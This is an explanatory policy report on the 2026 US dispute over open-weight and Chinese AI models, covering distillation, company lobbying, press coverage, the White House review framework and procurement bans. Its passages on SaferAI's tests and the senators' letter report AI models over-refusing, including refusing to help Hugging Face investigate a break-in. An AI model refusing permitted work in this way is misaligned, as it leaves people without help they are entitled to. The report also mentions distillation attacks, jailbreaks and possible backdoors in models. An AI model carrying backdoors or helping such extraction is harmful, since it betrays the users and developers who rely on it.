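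The headline figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and it covers only "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers can still buy ordinary written answers, and the student model trained on summarised reasoning scored within nine points of the one trained on the full reasoning. Radar Digital reported that Anthropic also admitted it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the new measures together, and did not know how long the gains would last.

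Even so, opponents of sanctions, such as Sacks, can use the results to argue that if a company can stop most of the extraction by itself within months, the government has less reason to punish distillers with measures that also hurt American users of their models. Anthropic concludes instead that other developers, cloud platforms and hosting companies should build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to whichever model has the weakest ones. Better defences also don't stop distillers from using what they have already collected.

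Lambert expects distillation from closed models to matter less. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open-weight models have also become good enough to serve as teachers. Anyone with the hardware to run K3 can read its full probabilities at every step and use them for the classic method of distillation, which Claude's customers cannot do.

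## Where Anthropic and OpenAI stood

OpenAI and Anthropic sold the closed models that K3 threatened to undercut. The New York Times reported in July, citing five people, that both companies had lobbied the administration to restrict open models. In public, Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban, and OpenAI's president avoided saying whether he opposed one.

The report and the public statements can both be true, because a company can ask for sanctions, purchasing rules or compulsory tests without asking for a ban. The Business Times, also citing five people, wrote only that the companies had raised concerns about Chinese open models. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that both companies had pushed the government to treat Chinese distillation as a national security threat, and that this prompted officials to threaten sanctions. If so, the companies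 helped bring about a threat of sanctions against developers of open models without having to argue against open weights.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI was interested in open models partly for competitive reasons from early on. In October 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. In an email that emerged in the *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit (quoted in Willison, 2026), he wrote that such a release would discourage rivals from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

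By February 2025 Altman thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though Willison also recorded him saying that not all his colleagues agreed. That August the company published its first open-weight models in about five years, after many Chinese ones had appeared, according to Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*.

In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI test these models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a legal deadline. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. Neither proposal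 singled out open or Chinese models. Because OpenAI did not propose a pass mark, the rule for agencies would have kept them from using K3 only until it had been through such an evaluation.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, took a much harsher line. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, he warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open models, as Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) summarised it. He argued that nobody could finance frontier development if most people used models they did not pay for. Ball and OpenAI both said he was not stating company policy.

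Ball also predicted that the administration would discourage Chinese models by creating regulatory risk, and David Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture on behalf of his new employer. Ball replied that he had not meant to recommend "ill-justified soft-law discouragement" of Chinese models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, nevertheless called him AI's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Michael's more substantive objection was that government agencies had used a democratic process, not a "Deep State scheme", to block their staff from using Chinese AI.

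OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a softer line with journalists on 23 July. He said that "having more models is a good thing" and that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese models with the administration. He suggested that a ban might distract from how to evaluate any model, whoever made it, but would not say he opposed one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face…*). Brockman denied only that he himself had discussed a ban, so colleagues could have asked for something narrower.

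OpenAI signed the open letter soon after it appeared. Signing was a clear change of tone from Ball's warning a week earlier, but it did not require OpenAI to abandon its June proposals, because the letter opposes "premature restrictions" and an evaluation that cannot block a release restricts very little. OpenAI also remained worried about open models. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports a post in which Brockman noted that open-weight models only months behind the frontier in hacking ability were already available.

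### Amodei's post of 27 July

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described it as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depended on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered late on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and conceded that a ban would protect American developers from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Sacks and others had accused the company of using safety to defend its business.

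Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address either of his main fears. His greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He thought this danger did not depend on whether the weights were published, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security services. His other fear was that models would be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and a rule that only law-abiding companies would follow would not prevent that.

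This is a good argument about outside attackers, but US officials were also concerned that Chinese models might harm the companies using them, through insecure code or hidden backdoors. Limits on business use would at least address that risk.

Anthropic supported three other measures. Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips itself, so he thought this was the most direct way to keep its models behind. He also wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch and so lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls. Finally, he wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

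The first two measures would leave K3 available but could slow work on its successors. Amodei agreed with the letter that the response to distillers should be targeted, but he did not say how the government should deter them. Bessent had already threatened sanctions, which could have stopped large American cloud companies from offering K3. Amodei could therefore oppose a ban on business use and still get a policy with some of the same effects.

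Anthropic's earlier publications support his denial. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic mainly asks for testing, chip controls and protection against distillation, and does not ask for separate limits on open weights. But a testing requirement could still limit them.

### Could mandatory testing block an open release?

Under OpenAI's version, developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. That might embarrass a company into not releasing a dangerous model, but the decision would still be the company's.

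In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wrote that the government should have their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed high safety standards. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so the government would have to catch an unsafe open model in testing before its release.

Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to a developer that met two conditions. It would have to train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the line after about 16 trillion tokens:

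10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

That is a normal amount of text for a large model, so K3 probably met the computing condition. It is less clear whether Moonshot met the financial one. A smaller developer would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was. Anthropic acknowledged that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

Developers would test covered models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic suggested several ways an agency might respond if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, prohibit further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could make the agency go to court first, or bar it from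 acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Open and closed models would face the same rule, but an open model would fail it at a lower level of ability. The developer of a closed model can count its filters and monitoring as safeguards, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove such protections. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology but refused none of the dangerous tasks it was given. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A regulator could therefore reasonably approve Opus 4.7 and reject GLM-5.2, even though Opus 4.7 is more capable.

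Neither company said how capable an open model would have to be to fail a test. Anthropic kept its own Mythos 5 for trusted partners. By that rough standard, an open-weight model equally good at hacking should fail. K3 might have passed a hacking test in July, but K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5, probably would not have passed in November. GLM-5.3, released between the two, is harder to judge because it could build working exploits by itself. A test for biological risk might set a different limit.

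A regulator would have to decide this largely from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes several tiers of access, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe.

The larger difficulty is that Moonshot publishes its weights from China. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese Communist Party. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Without Chinese cooperation, mandatory testing would bind American developers of open models, such as Nvidia, while their strongest competitors could publish untested models. Washington could instead stop American companies from hosting models that had failed or skipped the tests. That would be narrower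 than a general ban on Chinese models, but it would still restrict legitimate businesses, and Amodei had argued that restricting them does nothing to stop attackers.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he meant using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations when Anthropic published its proposals in June. The argument intensified again in mid-August, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

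Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This is weak, second-hand evidence, and Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks made the more serious argument that a regulator would keep models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. He called such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He summarised the disagreement by saying that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he considered it "too powerful to centralize".

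Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. He also wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Kahn (2026) sided with him in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

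The exemptions would protect most startups, which would fall far below Anthropic's thresholds. They would do less for companies that publish frontier models, the competitors most likely to force Anthropic's prices down. Kahn's comparison with food safety rules has the same limitation. Those rules cost a large chain less per meal than a small restaurant, but both can still sell food. A testing rule, by contrast, could make it impossible to publish the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Delays are easier to fix, for example with the deadline OpenAI proposed for CAISI.

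None of this shows that Amodei's motive was commercial. Anthropic's own models would face the same tests, and the danger of irreversible release is real regardless of who profits from pointing it out. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called the whole debate "extremely opportunistic" and complained that everyone involved sometimes seemed to keep it shallow on purpose. That criticism also applies to Sacks's slogan, since Amodei had explicitly supported distributing models without dangerous capabilities.

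### Pacing the Frontier and the other blueprints

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed again on 28 July, when both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' call for international tools to pace automated AI development. The signatories, 1,324 by Willison's count on 2 August, feared that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and improve faster than people could understand or control.

The AI workers were not yet asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but did want the option of one, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta…* (2026). A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma.

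Support for the frontier lab employees' open letter was strongest at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reported an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, with 546 signatories at Anthropic (roughly 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 at Google (roughly 2%). Ball also signed, and wrote that failing to plan for a slowdown "would be negligent".

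The statement does not mention open weights, but any slowdown would have to deal with them. By most estimates in 2026, the best open models were three to seven months behind the closed frontier. If only the leading American companies paused for six months, Chinese developers could catch up and publish models that nobody could recall. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. OpenAI said it hoped to work on the tools with "the open-source community" and other laboratories.

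Axios set the statement beside four other proposals from the same fortnight:

| Date | Proposed by | Main request | What it would mean for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release | Voluntary reviews at first; later binding rules on access could block some releases |
| 24 July | Nvidia, Microsoft and co-signers | No premature restrictions on open models | Developers could keep publishing weights |
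| 27 July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory testing | The same tests as for closed models, with release depending on the result |
| 28 July | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide access to "personal superintelligence", so that a few companies and governments do not control AI | Open release would be one way to provide that access |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies | International tools for pacing AI development | Not mentioned, but a slowdown would need their developers to take part |

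Google signed the open letter less than two weeks after Hassabis made his proposal, and OpenAI signed it less than two months after calling for mandatory evaluations. Companies could therefore support both open models and testing, at least while nobody had to decide what should happen to an open model that failed the tests.

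## How the dispute was reported

The dispute was hard to report as a contest between two sides because, in late July 2026, a company could support open models, safety testing and action against Chinese distillers all at once. Many journalists still reported it that way, but they differed on who was on each side. Some set technology companies against the White House, while others set most of the industry against OpenAI and Anthropic. They also differed on what the dispute was about. The New York Times described a fight over market power, Axios a disagreement about safety, and several outlets another round in the rivalry between the United States and China.

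### The companies and the White House

An opinion article in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, gave the starkest account of a conflict between industry and government. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, wrote that the industry opposed such restrictions while "governments are seeking containment and restrictions". The documents don't strongly support this account, because the signatories addressed "policymakers" in general and did not criticise any White House decision, and the White House had not adopted a ban.

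Officials were also defending open models in public. On the day the letter came out, Axios reported that the administration was backing them while accusing Moonshot of theft. Axios wrote that this distinction might let officials act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the models that American businesses relied on. Kratsios made the distinction most clearly, and because he was a serving official, his posts are good evidence of the government's position.

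David Sacks's posts are weaker evidence, because he had given up his White House job in March. Readers could easily have missed that. Axios called him Trump's "former AI and crypto czar" on 29 June, "an outside White House AI adviser" on 20 July, and "Trump administration adviser David Sacks" on 22 July. The last description makes his attacks on the closed developers sound like government policy.

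Still, officials had discussed restrictions, and the companies had reason to act before anyone adopted them. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) accurately called the letter an effort to "head off potential government restrictions". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted on 15 October that the government had not yet put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

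The letter came closest to contradicting an announced position in its passage on distillation, published two days after Bessent threatened sanctions. Reuters reported that the administration was weighing sanctions over alleged theft, but it was less exact about the letter's audience. It wrote that the companies were making their case to "lawmakers", although most of the measures under discussion would have come from the executive branch without a vote in Congress.

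### "Ban" and "open source" in the headlines

Much of the talk of a ban came from an Axios report of 20 July. Axios opened by writing that the administration was "showing signs it could ban" the most advanced Chinese models, then quoted people who described slower and milder forms of pressure. This allowed other outlets to draw opposite headlines from the same article. Tom's Hardware reported a revived "push to ban Chinese AI models", while ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) emphasised purchasing rules and security warnings. The ChinaTechNews headline was closer to what Axios's sources described.

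Four days later, coverage of the letter began to use the word "ban". SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reported that the companies were asking policymakers not to ban open-source models. This has some basis in the letter, where the signatories wrote that the right response to the risks "is not to prohibit open weights". But they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". That request covers measures much milder than a ban, such as rules on hosting, but leaves room for later restrictions. The headline therefore made the companies' position look narrower and firmer than it was.

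Fox Business came closer to the letter's position but still distorted it slightly. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) wrongly implies that the companies had accepted narrow limits on models. The signatories opposed premature restrictions on models, whether broad or narrow. They used the phrase "sweeping restrictions" for limits on techniques such as distillation.

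The South China Morning Post used the letter's phrase "premature restrictions" in its headline, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026). The line below it said the companies had urged Washington not to "drive more users to Chinese AI systems", but the signatories had warned only about driving "innovation overseas". Tom's Hardware misquoted the letter's wording as "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" instead of "open models", though this barely changed the meaning.

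Reuters, Semafor and the South African site IT-Online all used "open-source" in their headlines. IT-Online's article, *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (Gibson, 2026), also printed the full letter, in which Nvidia and its co-signers used "open source" only for software and called the models "open-weight" or simply "open". Shepard's Bloomberg story and Chow used the correct term, "open-weight".

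Confusing open-weight models with open-source software led to mistakes about security. SiliconANGLE wrote that researchers can search for vulnerabilities when a model's "code is publicly available", and Lichtenberg described researchers auditing code, whereas the signatories wrote that outsiders could examine a model's behaviour. Open weights do not give outsiders readable source code, so these reports made the letter's security argument look better supported than it was. The signatories contributed to the confusion by comparing open-weight models with open-source software at length.

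### Was the letter about Chinese models?

Quartz (2026), summarising a New York Times article on 28 July, said the dispute was over whether Chinese models should stay openly accessible. It then listed the letter's supporters as though they had taken a position on that question. Forlini's Fortune headline made the same connection that day, but Shepard had reported in Fortune four days earlier that the letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

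The letter did not ask for access to Chinese models, but the confusion is understandable. The startups and Huang had both explicitly defended that access in the two days before the letter, and Semafor had accurately reported their comments together in a story about Chinese AI.

A story solely about Chinese models also leaves out the government's action against Claude Fable 5, which Willison considered a reason for the letter.

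Lichtenberg gave the fullest account of the rivalry between the United States and China. He reported that 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which was meant to rival American-led AI governance. He thought Xi's speech on openness the next day created "a genuine problem" for the American companies' message. But he placed Huang closer to Beijing's view of openness than OpenAI or Anthropic were, which shows that the rivalry between the countries cannot explain why American companies disagreed with one another.

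Chow's article appeared in his newspaper's section on the US-China trade war. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, summarised the letter almost paragraph by paragraph, including its admission that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It left out China altogether, including K3 and the American accusations of theft. Xinhua's account was among the most faithful to the text, but it did not explain why the companies had written the letter that week. The omission also spared the state agency from repeating a charge that China's government denied.

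### How OpenAI ended up on both sides

The coverage was most inconsistent about OpenAI. On 24 July, The Next Web presented the company as a holdout. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted it among the three largest companies missing from the letter, with Google and Anthropic. On 27 July, The Peak, a newsletter, still put OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and "virtually everyone else" on the other, although OpenAI had signed by then.

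| Date | Account | Position given to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Axios | United with Anthropic "against open models" |
| 23 July | Semafor | Warning, like Anthropic, about Chinese open models |
| 24 July | Constantin, Lichtenberg | Absent from the letter |
| 25 July | TechRadar, Xinhua | A signatory |
| 26 July | Semafor | A later supporter of the letter |
| 27 July | Axios | A signatory that sells mostly closed models |
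| 27 July | Gibson, The Peak | Lobbying for restrictions |
| 28 July | Forlini | A signatory, possibly worried about government control |
| 2 August | Axios | Its chief executive "trying to occupy both sides" |

Some reports differ only because of when they were published. Constantin and Lichtenberg were correct at the time, because OpenAI's name had not yet appeared. Xinhua reported that 32 organisations, including OpenAI, had issued the call on Friday, but the first version had 25 names and OpenAI was not among them. Tom's Hardware's headline still described OpenAI as absent after the company had signed. Just Security misdated the letter to 27 July, perhaps because Nvidia launched its security alliance that day.

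The newsletter The Peak based its division of the two sides on reports that OpenAI was lobbying for tighter controls, which signing the letter did not rule out. It counted the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, among the supporters of open models. The timing of the signatures does not explain this division, because Google and OpenAI joined the letter over the same weekend.

OpenAI's public position also changed less than the headlines suggest. Axios's headline on 22 July was about the two companies uniting against open models, but the article described them warning about the risks of powerful open models, which is a weaker claim. Axios quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. OpenAI later gave the New York Times much the same answer,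 according to The Decoder.

Even the word "unite" needed qualification, because Axios reported in the same article that OpenAI had just endorsed a weaker version of a Massachusetts AI safety bill than Anthropic had. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI's did neither.

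After OpenAI signed, some coverage focused on Anthropic alone. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* said Anthropic had been "cast as the villain of the story" and reported Amodei's reply that the company had never advocated a ban. Fierce Network also described the letter's supporters as mounting an "Nvidia-organized" defence of open models, and Semafor called the document "Huang's letter". Willison's account that Microsoft organised the letter received much less attention, perhaps because Huang's first post on X made a better story.

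### Money and safety

The New York Times account, as The Decoder summarised it, focused on business. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both planning to go public, would secure their market position by persuading the White House to act. The executives prepared their response through private messages, phone calls and video conferences. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", with security arguments added to a contest over money and market power.

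Axios took the companies' stated beliefs more seriously. It described "competing theories of danger", in which Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg feared control by a small group, while Amodei feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Axios better summarized what the two sides published, while The New York Times reported more on how they behaved in private.

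The documents do not support a simple story of profit against safety, because both sides had commercial interests and both made safety arguments.

### Named sources, unnamed sources and disclosures

Kratsios, Bessent, Amodei and Huang all spoke or wrote publicly, so readers could check what they had said, but they could not check most of the reporting on private meetings. The most damaging claim about the closed developers came from one unnamed source in Axios's 20 July report, who said that leading AI companies "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source named no company or meeting, and "allies" could mean investors, lobbyists or sympathetic researchers. Amodei's public denial a week later covered only Anthropic.

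The New York Times had more sources for its account. Several independent accounts of the same discussions are better evidence than one, but sources in industry and government may also have wanted to influence the outcome. Padilla, unusually, gave his name, but he offered an interpretation of the dispute, not a first-hand account of a meeting.

Other outlets dropped some of these cautions when they retold the story. The Peak kept the word "reportedly" when it described the lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic, but Gibson stated as fact that they were lobbying for more restrictions.

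The Decoder noted that the New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The lawsuit gives the newspaper an interest in how the public sees both companies, but no obvious reason to favour either side in this dispute. The Times reported that Microsoft was resisting restrictions that OpenAI was seeking, and both companies eventually signed the letter.

Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article and that an editor had verified the information. Forlini disclosed a source's political interests, reporting that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had become a leading Trump donor with a $26 million gift to the political committee MAGA Inc. In its report on the letter, SiliconANGLE asked readers to support it by buying Amazon's cloud services through its links. Amazon later signed the letter.

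## What the government did from August to December 2026

The White House settled its rules for American closed models first. On 4 August it met staff from leading technology companies to discuss the review scheme that Trump's June order had called for. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the scheme would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who spoke to POLITICO. The White House had yet to decide what to do about Chinese models. By 18 November, according to Reuters, officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over them. Most of the narrower measures that took the place of a ban came from Congress and concerned what the government could buy.

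### The August framework

The framework covers closed American models that show the most advanced hacking abilities on benchmark tests. Xinhua, citing American press reports, wrote that a company can voluntarily submit such a model to the government for testing shortly before releasing it. Axios reported that the company and the government agree on security terms for the testing.

It is unclear which models qualify. According to Xinhua, the Wall Street Journal reported that developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as "most advanced", though people familiar with the framework expected it to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The White House did not plan to publish the document, so outsiders cannot check the threshold. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) called the safety measures "secret" and reported that lawmakers were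 attacking the administration's AI strategy as ad hoc.

The scheme is voluntary, but companies have strong reasons to take part. A source told Axios that the scheme relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and some industry representatives thought it risky to release a model without a review. After the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, a company that skipped the review could expect little leniency from the government if someone found a jailbreak in its model.

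Axios also reported that the framework explicitly rules out any reading of it as a restriction on open models "once they've been released". Read literally, this protects models only after publication, when the government could do little about them anyway, and leaves room for testing them beforehand. POLITICO's sources described a full exemption, but Xinhua reported that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities improved sharply. Both accounts can be right if the exemption is the current practice and not a permanent commitment.

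The clause also limits only the framework, so it does not stop the Treasury from imposing sanctions or Commerce from using the Entity List. Because the document is unpublished and voluntary, a developer would find it hard to rely on the clause in court.

### Did the exemption favour Chinese developers?

Some experts told Axios that the framework could give Chinese competitors an edge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models were largely the same. He thought the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed American developers more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, said the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost, which is probably not what they want".

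Under the June order, a review could delay an American developer's release by up to 30 days, a delay Moonshot did not face. The full 30 days would use up between a seventh and a third of the American lead, which most estimates in 2026 put at three to seven months. The loss would be smaller if the government tested a model while the company was still preparing to launch it.

Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI work at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He said it set up cooperation with developers before release, while officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. The source who had spoken of good graces made the same point, saying "China doesn't care about that."

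Hoefer's reply is convincing about the exemption. Moonshot would not have volunteered K3 for an American security review, so including open models would have added work only for American developers such as Nvidia, which were already behind their Chinese competitors. The critics are right that the framework burdens closed American models and leaves Chinese models alone, but that burden comes from the decision to review closed models at all, and extending the reviews to open models would not have reduced it.

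### Why the broad measures stalled

The New York Times, as summarised by The Decoder, attributed the administration's retreat from sanctions and other broad measures to the outcry from Silicon Valley. By then Nvidia's alliance for open security tools had grown to more than 230 members.

The timing supports this explanation, since Bessent threatened sanctions two days before the letter and the government imposed none in the following months. But the newspaper's sources included people in the industry, who had reason to credit their own campaign. Officials would probably also rather say that they had listened to American business than that they were avoiding a quarrel with Beijing.

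By mid-October, Zhou wrote, officials had still not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. They had reason to avoid a quarrel with China before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, due in September, and similar concerns had reportedly held up Entity List designations in 2025. But if the visit had been the only obstacle, they could have acted in October.

Diplomatic caution evidently lasted beyond September. In November, the US Trade Representative extended all 178 exclusions from one set of tariffs on Chinese goods until 9 January 2027, citing continuing discussions with China, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). Tariffs are a separate policy, but the extension shows that the talks still affected trade decisions. Reuters' sources said the same month that officials wanted a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without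 angering "industry or Beijing", which suggests that both explanations for the retreat are partly right.

The administration was also reluctant to regulate AI more broadly. The same Newsroom America report described recommendations by a White House task force to limit the regulatory liability of companies hit by AI-driven cyberattacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily reported weaknesses and incidents in good faith. A year earlier, officials had considered making companies that hosted Chinese models liable for breaches. A company could be both a host and a victim, so the two ideas could conflict.

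Anthropic's October defences against distillation further weakened the case for sanctions. Zhou reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested such defences could reduce the need for the government to step in. Sanctions also faced practical difficulties, because the Entity List does not stop Americans from using a listed company's models and the administration had never published its evidence against Moonshot.

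The industry's protest probably best explains why the administration backed off when it did. Diplomacy and the weakness of the available tools seem to better explain why it did not return to the broad measures in the autumn.

### Two letters from the Senate

Senators were meanwhile pressing the administration for different things. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 29 July in a letter published the next day as *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026). He wanted strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a wider ban on Chinese models in government, and support for an open American alternative.

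Cotton noted that the Pentagon already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek and that other agencies had blocked it internally. He proposed extending these bans to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. He was especially worried about Cursor's Kimi-based agent, because large defence contractors used Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. He also argued that Chinese models might contain backdoors and that audits offered only "limited assurances".

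Cotton did not ask Lutnick to stop ordinary companies from using Chinese models. But his letter does not say whether the proposed ban on "contractor use" would cover everything a contractor does or only its work on federal contracts. The broader ban would affect a large part of American business. Microsoft, for example, sells software to the government, and Cotton complained that it was considering DeepSeek for one of its products, Copilot Cowork. Under the narrower ban, Microsoft could go on offering Chinese models to its other customers.

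Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and three other officials on 3 August. They blamed the administration for part of the demand for Chinese models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They argued that customers who could lose access to an American model overnight, without explanation, would plan around that risk, and that inexpensive Chinese models were the obvious alternative.

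As evidence, the senators noted that shares in a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled in price after the government suspended Fable 5, and that the American models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. The share price is weak evidence, since investors may have had other reasons to buy. The Hugging Face case is stronger, but the senators also suggested that American developers were making their models refuse too much out of fear of the government, which is harder to prove.

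The senators asked nine questions and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. They asked which legal powers the administration meant to use, who decided, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability. They also asked whether the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI might have encouraged people to adopt Chinese models. They wanted Congress eventually to write public standards into law. The White House presented its framework to companies the next day but kept it secret, so the public got no answer to most of these questions from it.

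### Rules for what the government buys

Federal purchasing was the easiest place to act, because the government needs no special power over foreign companies to decide what it buys. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* traces this approach to a 2019 defence law in which Congress banned telecommunications equipment associated with Huawei and other Chinese companies from the defence supply chain.

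Section 1532 of the defence law for 2026 already prohibited the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Freshfields explains that the ban also covers contractors while they carry out defence and intelligence contracts. This is narrower than a ban covering everything a contractor does.

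The Senate's 2027 defence bill would go further. Zhou reports that section 1651 would require the Pentagon to issue binding guidance against buying, deploying or using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. The guidance would also cover "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

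The bill predates K3 and the letter. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk, five weeks before Moonshot launched K3. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Before the bill could go to Trump, the Senate had to pass its version, negotiators had to agree on a common text, and both chambers had to approve that text. Since Congress passes a defence bill every year, section 1651 had a better chance of becoming law than a stand-alone bill, but negotiators could drop or weaken it.

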